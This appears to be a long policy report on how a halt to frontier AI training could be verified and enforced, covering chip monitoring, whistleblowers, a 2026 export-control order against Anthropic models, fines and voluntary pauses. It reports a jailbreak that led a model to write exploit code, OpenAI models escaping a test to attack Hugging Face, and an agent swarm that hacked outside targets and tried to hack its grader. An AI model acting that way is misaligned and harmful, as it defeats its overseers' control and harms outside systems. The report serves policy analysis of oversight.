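A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, supervising processor that counts the chip's calculations and passes a receipt to the next chip. The receipts for a finished model would add up to its total training compute. This would largely solve the accounting problem, and it could reveal the total without revealing the model. But it would take several years to develop, and every government involved would have to be confident that no other had tampered with the design.

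A third control would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could run the model on unapproved chips without a key. It could delay a release or make theft less useful, but the developer could still use the model internally.

A secure version of the button does not exist yet for chips in data centres, though PauseAI may call the button "already built" in some ways. It would also create a new kind of power, because an authority that could refuse a licence for a forbidden training run could also refuse one for every lawful service on the same chips.

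### Asking the people who work there

Many people work on a frontier model, and any of them might reveal that a company had not stopped. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors, according to Scher and colleagues. The treaty they propose would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who reported a violation. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented such a report, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

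Witnesses can reveal what instruments at a declared site would miss, such as a second site or a false entry in the register. They can also say whether a company is keeping a loosely worded promise. Relying on witnesses requires no new technology, but it works only if someone knows about the violation and is willing to report it. A small, loyal team might not include such a person. Interviews could also expose trade secrets unless inspectors asked only about compliance.

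The treaty would let a researcher's home government supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But a researcher who knew of a secret government project would be unlikely to speak freely in front of that government. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, which seems better.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times below include both designing a method and introducing it.

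| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | How much computing power a company has, and where |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Hardware and layout |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Very little about the work |
| Power and traffic patterns | High | Under 2 years | Code, during the first check |
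| Repeating part of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years | Ideally only whether the results match |
| Sealed supervising processors | Medium | 2–5 years | Ideally only whether the chip kept to the rules |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Whatever the witness tells them |

For these ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume political determination comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have little confidence in most of them. The ratings also measure whether someone could introduce a method, not whether it would catch a violation. For example, they give a "high" rating to letting developers report their own test results, but add that this provides very little assurance.

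### Progress that needs few chips

All the checks on chips rely on frontier training needing many of them, but research often needs far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s are half the size of the smallest cluster in the treaty's register, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which a training run needs approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

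The treaty's limits on research are meant to close this gap. They would cover work on better training algorithms, methods for training across distant sites, and faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

Scher lists 28 ways to check such limits and sees some reasons for hope. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. If inspectors were watching the bigger clusters, they could review each training run for unfamiliar methods. This would prevent a secret group from using declared chips to apply its discoveries, although it would not reveal the original experiments. An AI system could do the review and report only whether the code broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would first have to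 make sure nobody could deceive it.

Testing finished models could also provide a warning. If models kept improving during a halt, someone was probably still making progress. But nobody can accurately predict how capable a model should be, and some models detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat an unexpected result only as a reason to investigate.

The number of people involved is more manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

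Automation could weaken these checks on people. Today a secret project needs experts and chips, and any of the experts might report it. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only the chips. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and recommends whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best ways to find them.

### Checking companies and checking other states

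A government can inspect its own companies much more easily than companies in another country. It can require them to declare their chips and, with the right laws, search their buildings and demand their suppliers' records. Its police can pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, which would be a serious breach of sovereignty in another country. Officials can also read a company's code under confidentiality rules without handing it to a rival state.

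When states check each other, each has to consider that the other government may be running the secret project or helping to hide it. Scher and Thiergart plan for opponents that might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want checks that make a violation at least a hundred times harder. The checks that reveal the most are the hardest for governments to accept, because a foreign inspector who reads the code of a frontier model could take home knowledge that the inspector's own country wants. Much of the technology still to be developed, such as the sealed processors and the trusted data centre, is meant to solve this problem. A government that only wanted to know whether Google had stopped a large training run could start with inspectors, records and access to the code.

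The treaty's rules for surprise inspections show how hard it is for one country to check on another. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. After a refusal, the other country would be suspicious but still wouldn't know what was in the building. Scher's later paper suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. The treaty's main safeguard is that both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies, and would receive everything the inspectors learned.

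A government can check companies at home more easily than abroad, but it may choose not to look very hard if officials see a company as a national asset. That is one reason the treaty places foreign inspectors at approved training runs. Small clusters are hard to find in either case, and even the domestic search for groups of 16 to 100 chips would continue for up to two years.

### What the checks would cost

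Checks could seriously disrupt lawful work, especially at first. Under the treaty, if inspectors could not tell whether a site was following the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think chips would have to be inspected constantly on site or shut down until better monitoring was ready. Slower connections could also restrict image and video services, which move more data than text services do.

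Owners of smaller clusters, between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, would have to move their chips to a shared, monitored building and use them remotely, while a large data centre could stay where it was. The rules would also cover hardware that could train AI but is used for something else, such as military or scientific computing. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but do not estimate them.

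The limits on research would reduce privacy the most. To prevent anyone from using an existing model for forbidden work, inspectors might require software that scanned every request and answer. Companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, but an outside authority would need proof that the scanning was complete. Scher's list also includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, workplaces without personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance and political repression, or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that reported only violations would be less intrusive, but someone would still have to decide what counted as a violation.

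## Does a government have the legal power to stop a large AI company?

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run can do little about it unless the law lets someone order the company to stop. In 2023 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter. The paper argued that no American federal or state body had "clear legal authority" to halt the training of large AI systems. Three years later, the government's order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on an export law and did not restrict training.

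### The 2023 argument

Brookings used the example of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and protects competition. A moratorium would make rival companies stop and later restart together, which is close to the opposite of competition. Congress could pass a new law under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate trade between states, but Brookings noted that this power has limits. It also saw a "good (though untested)" argument that the First Amendment, which protects receiving information as well as speech, gives a company the right to train on any data it has lawfully obtained. It expected an immediate court challenge to any moratorium.

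The Commerce Clause seems unlikely to stop Congress from halting AI development at a large company. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such crops could affect the national market. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a model for sale in every state is much easier to treat as interstate commerce.

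The outcome of a First Amendment challenge is harder to predict. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. But a compute threshold limits the number of calculations regardless of what the data contain, and courts are usually more lenient towards rules that do not depend on content. A ban on training with particular material would be harder to defend. Congress could therefore probably halt training by passing a law. Until it does, officials have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

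### The order of 12 June 2026

Export controls are the power officials have used most forcefully. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which American goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"). The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

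Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026).

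Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick's stated reason for the restrictions was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not say what those services could do with the models or how officials had assessed the risk. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, noted that he gave no basis for the need for restrictions.

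Anthropic learned from conversations with officials that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed minor flaws that were already known. It considered the order disproportionate for a product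 with hundreds of millions of users, and argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found them too, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did little to keep this particular ability from a foreign intelligence service. It may still have been a useful precaution, since a jailbreak that works on minor flaws might lead someone to a better one.

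### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown considers both uses novel in its analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

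The biggest difficulty is that customers who use a model over the internet never receive it, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

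Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible answer that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But the export rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreign national as a deemed export, even though a programmer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

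Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology, which the rules define broadly as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That could justify controls on dangerous answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with a provision about particular countries, since it applied to Canadians and Russians alike.

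Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because it had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It filed the suit in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "existential", according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reported Legion's argument that the order went beyond what three laws allow: the export control act, the emergency powers act and the law on how agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before a judge had ruled on whether the order was legal.

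### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models. Customers began to regain access the next day.

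In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reported these terms from Lutnick's letter and added that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models with important national security capabilities and to provide some of its computing power for government research.

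The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick had ordered the models restricted by the user's nationality, whereas the classifier restricts what anyone can do with Fable 5. Foreign nationals regained access along with everyone else. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners.

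### How far the order went

The case is strong evidence that a government can make a large AI firm stop at least some of its activities. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It thought the order was wrong and had reasonable legal arguments against it, yet it complied within hours. If Sacks' account is right, Anthropic had just refused an informal request to do much the same thing, so the threat of penalties under a binding order would explain why it complied.

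Compliance was also easier to check than it would be for a halt to training, because customers would have noticed at once if the models were still running. The order did not restrict training or require Anthropic to delete weights, and the company's American staff could still have worked on both models.

An export order could still slow development through its effect on employees. Giving a model's weights to a foreign engineer fits the definition of a deemed export much better than answering a customer's question does. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix a safety problem, and that over time it would make foreign experts harder to recruit. A government could use the rule to slow a firm, but it would be a poor substitute for a moratorium because citizens and permanent residents could keep working. The effect would therefore depend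 on who worked at the firm.

The formal order applied to one company, but the government also put informal pressure on at least one other. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. After the order, companies had good reason to take such requests seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the government's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

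### An order without published reasons

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether he had followed the steps the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

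Kessler answered only part of this when he testified a month later. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike export licences, do not need the formal agreement of other departments. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The bureau had not made that evaluation, and Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. But Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's view changed or whether the order was based on something else.

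The administration's history with the company made the silence more damaging. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government was not planning similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The order may have been a sound response to a real danger, but a government could have issued the same letter to punish a critic.

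This strengthens the argument for a transparent regulator on practical grounds as well as on principle. OpenAI and Google could not learn from Lutnick's letter which abilities would lead to an order against them or how strong a safeguard had to be. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

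Officials do, however, have good reasons to act quickly and keep some details secret. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, months of public consultation would have left attackers free to use it, and publishing the details would have helped them. But officials could publish the standard they apply without revealing the method of attack, and the four members of Congress offered to hear sensitive evidence in a classified meeting. The June order lasted until Lutnick chose to end it. A law could instead let officials act at once but make an order expire unless they justified it to a court or an independent body within a few weeks.

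### Other powers over AI companies

The remaining federal powers are less direct. The table gives a rough reading of how far each could go without a new law.

| Power | Training | Release or use |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can keep foreign staff away from a model | Can block foreign users, if courts accept that access is an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Little hold over a purely American project | Can restrict dealings with foreigners, with an exception for information |
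| Defense Production Act | Can support reporting duties; no clear power to forbid | No clear power to forbid |
| Pentagon purchasing rules | None | Can exclude a model from military supply chains |
| Consumer protection law | Possible where a company has broken the law, for example in collecting data | Can stop unfair or deceptive practices |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop some cloud services to Russia, so it covers remote services more clearly than the export rules do. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", and the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that a model and its answers might qualify. The essay also considers a 2019 emergency order on communications technology, which officials designed to keep out risky imports. Neither the act nor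 the order fits an American company that trains a model in the United States on its own chips.

The Defense Production Act has come closer to regulating AI training. It lets the president collect information about industry and require companies to fill government orders before others. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Companies that reported a run were free to continue it, but officials would have learned from the reports which companies to watch.

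The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic shows how unpredictable the courts can be. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which led federal agencies to remove Claude and business partners to reconsider their contracts. In March Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal court in Northern California found it to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Judges may therefore defer to the government on security even where another court has found retaliation.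 The designation affected who could buy from Anthropic but did not restrict what the company could train.

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the commission had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and the company warned investors that the investigation could change how it designs its models.

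The FTC can go further than Brookings' description of its mission suggests, because it can undo training that has already happened. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with customers' photos. But the FTC has to show that a particular company treated people unfairly or deceived them. It would have little basis for a case against a developer that described its model honestly and obtained its data lawfully, however dangerous the model might become.

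### What a new law would have to add

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, set up only a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, doubted that the government could compel a less cooperative company to take part.

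The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the government can control foreigners' use of a model, but it would not give officials any authority over training. The Senate draft of September 2026 would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models. For the government to halt training, Congress would have to explicitly authorize it, define which training runs the law covers, and name the body that decides. State and European AI laws place some duties on developers, but they do not give the federal government this power. As Brookings observed in 2023, an American statute would not bind a foreign company training abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading to other countries, but that the United States could still regulate it better at home.

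### Moratoria on data centres

Some American towns and counties have used their ordinary powers over land to pass binding moratoria on data centre construction, usually because residents worry about water, electricity or noise. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted to halt new data centres for one year after an outcry over a large project near the city's wells. The developer had already withdrawn its application and never named the company that would use the site. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay.

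Neither vote interrupted any company's training. A firm that cannot build in one town can usually apply in another, and local moratoria do not generally shut down data centres that are already running. Moratoria would matter more if several states with many planned sites adopted them together, but even then they would only limit expansion, as a cut in the supply of chips would.

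## Would companies obey a halt, and what would make them?

In June 2026 Anthropic complied within hours with an order it thought was wrong. A halt to training would be a harder test. The company would lose its next product as well as its current lead, the halt might last for years, and a training run is much easier to hide than a service with hundreds of millions of users. Some companies would probably obey any clear law. Others might weigh what they could gain by continuing against what they would risk.

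### Why a company might continue even if it wanted everyone to stop

Suppose two companies are equally close to building a more powerful model, and each must decide whether to stop or continue. The invented figures below give each company's gain or loss over a year, in billions of dollars, compared with a halt that both observed. Company A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B stops | B continues |
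|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −15, +10 |
| **A continues** | +10, −15 | −5, −5 |

If both companies continue, each loses $5 billion because it spends heavily to keep up with the other and risks a serious accident. A company that continues alone gains $10 billion by taking the other's customers.

Company A does better by continuing, whatever Company B does. If B stops, A can gain $10 billion by continuing. If B continues, A loses $5 billion by continuing and $15 billion by stopping. B has the same choice, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

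A credible penalty changes the result. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of catching a company that continues, and would fine it $24 billion if caught. The expected fine is $12 billion, so a company that continues now expects to lose $2 billion if its rival stops and $17 billion if its rival continues. Stopping is the better choice in both cases. Neither company has to trust the other, because each knows that the other faces the same fine.

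Reliable verification can work without a fine if each company promises to stop only as long as the other does. Suppose A secretly continues, and B finds out after a month and resumes. A gains about $0.8 billion in the first month but loses about $4.6 billion over the other eleven, so it would have done better to stop. With these figures, A profits from cheating only if it can hide the work for more than four months.

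That calculation assumes that B can restart immediately and that A's lead does not grow by itself. If A's new model made its research much faster, even a month's head start might be enough to win. Verification also does little for a company that expects its rival to ignore the halt from the start. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer to keep racing even if its rival would halt too, in which case only a penalty would stop it.

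### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine times the chance of detection is greater than the gain from breaking the halt. If the gain is $10 billion, a fine of a little over $11 billion is enough when the chance of detection is 90%. The fine must exceed $20 billion when the chance is 50%, and $100 billion when it is 10%.

The real gain could be much larger than $10 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If continuing alone protected only 5% of that value, the gain would be $70 billion. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $140 billion to outweigh that gain.

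The largest fines in current AI laws are mostly far smaller. The table assumes a company with $400 billion in annual turnover, close to the 2025 turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Law | Largest fine | Gain it could deter at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher | $14 billion |
| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $6 billion |
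| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | $1.5 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |

None of these laws forbids a large training run, so the comparison is only about the size of the fines. The highest European fine is for practices such as social scoring, and the two state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A moratorium with the 3% fine would deter only companies with more than about $670 billion in turnover from pursuing the $10 billion gain, and the state fines are tiny compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

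Legislators could raise the fines, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If its managers believed that losing the race would ruin the company anyway, even a ruinous fine might not deter them. Fines also tend to come late, and a company could appeal for years while using the forbidden model to earn the money for the fine.

### Orders, chips and prison

An order to stop lowers the fine needed to deter a company, because it takes away part of the gain. Suppose that officials who detect a run shut it down after a month and prevent the company from using the result. The company then keeps at most a twelfth of the $10 billion if it is caught, and the full amount if it is not. At a 50% chance of detection, its expected gain falls to about $5.4 billion, and a fine of $11 billion would be enough to deter it, rather than $20 billion. But this works only if the company obeys the order, so officials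 need some way to enforce it.

Officials could enforce a halt by ordering cloud companies to cut off a defiant developer's access to chips, which they could do without calculating a fine. But this would also interrupt the developer's lawful services. A government might hesitate to disconnect hundreds of millions of people, and a company that expected it to hesitate might risk defying the halt. Google would be harder to cut off because it owns its data centres, although it still depends on outside manufacturers for new chips.

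Personal liability falls on the people who make the decision, whereas a company can pay a fine with its shareholders' money. Under the export control law that Lutnick used in June, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Liability would also give engineers a strong reason to refuse to take part in a secret run, or to report it. But it is hard to prove who knew, especially in a large company where many people approve small parts of a project.

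### What happened to the voluntary promises

Companies have also promised to restrain themselves without any of these penalties. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The commitment applied even if other companies kept training, in which case Anthropic would be in the position of the company that lost $15 billion in the example. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

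An accident soon brought the idea back. In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, escaped from a closed test and reached the open internet. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have material they could use to complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases in which models had hacked outside systems, but those models already had internet access, either by design or by mistake.

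This incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He thought this had greatly sped up progress since the summer.

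Amodei had considered a pause pointless in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He now believed an extra year or two would be valuable. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Of these proposals, Anthropic immediately committed only to admitting evaluators.

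Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that rivals quickly endorsed the plan and that OpenAI had already been looking for someone to slow the race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also supported the call, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but that parts needed more thought. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but was more concerned with spreading AI's benefits widely.

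This roughly matches the payoff table. Companies that each prefer a joint slowdown should be willing to endorse one, and they give up nothing by doing so until they have to act first.

Amodei has a theory, the "race to the top", of why acting first might also benefit a company. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this happens often enough, safety helps companies recruit, and they gain less by continuing alone.

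OpenAI's promise to let in evaluators too fits Amodei's theory, but a company sacrifices much less by letting in evaluators than by giving up a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, and so it also encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

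His critics made the same complaint more publicly in November. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a damaged reputation could have been expensive. But nobody has shown that the statement cost the company money or changed its plans.

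### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The two companies could solve their problem with a contract in which both promise to stop, but that contract could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Individuals who violate the act can face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

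A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could probably share test results or develop a common safety standard with less risk. A joint limit on how fast they improve their products would be much closer to the engineers' agreement.

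Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He was right that a company can legally act alone. But a company that holds back alone loses more than it would if its rivals held back too, and antitrust law puts that joint restraint at legal risk.

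Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to slow down. It could also order every company to slow down, which would make an agreement among them unnecessary. Informal approval from the White House would protect companies less, because state governments and private customers can also bring antitrust cases.

### The White House accord

The White House did give its blessing to a safety agreement on 29 September 2026. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

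1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

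The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These layers could make it harder for a manager to hide a dangerous model from the board. But the accord does not limit training or the pace of progress, or create new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

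Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Outside auditors might raise the chance of detection, but there is no fine. A board could dismiss an executive who ignored the auditors, but it also answers to shareholders, who may want the company to continue. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use, were not among the six companies that signed.

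An example of the problem appeared on the day of the signing. According to a New York Times report cited by Basu, OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, and some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is correct, the company had people who saw the danger but no one who could make the executives listen. The fourth layer is meant to supply that person, but it will work only if the board's committee is willing to overrule management. Amodei called the accord "a start", and it leaves open whether Congress should later turn the measures into law.

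Companies can also easily leave voluntary arrangements. Britain had no power to require Anthropic to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the country's AI Security Institute for testing, and White reported that the company had decided not to, in the same month that Amodei published his plan for outside evaluators.

### What companies have actually slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless delayed some real work since August 2026, without any order to do so.

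| Announced or begun | Company | What it delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Product launches |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, until at least January | Research and development |
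| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days after training | Research with older models |

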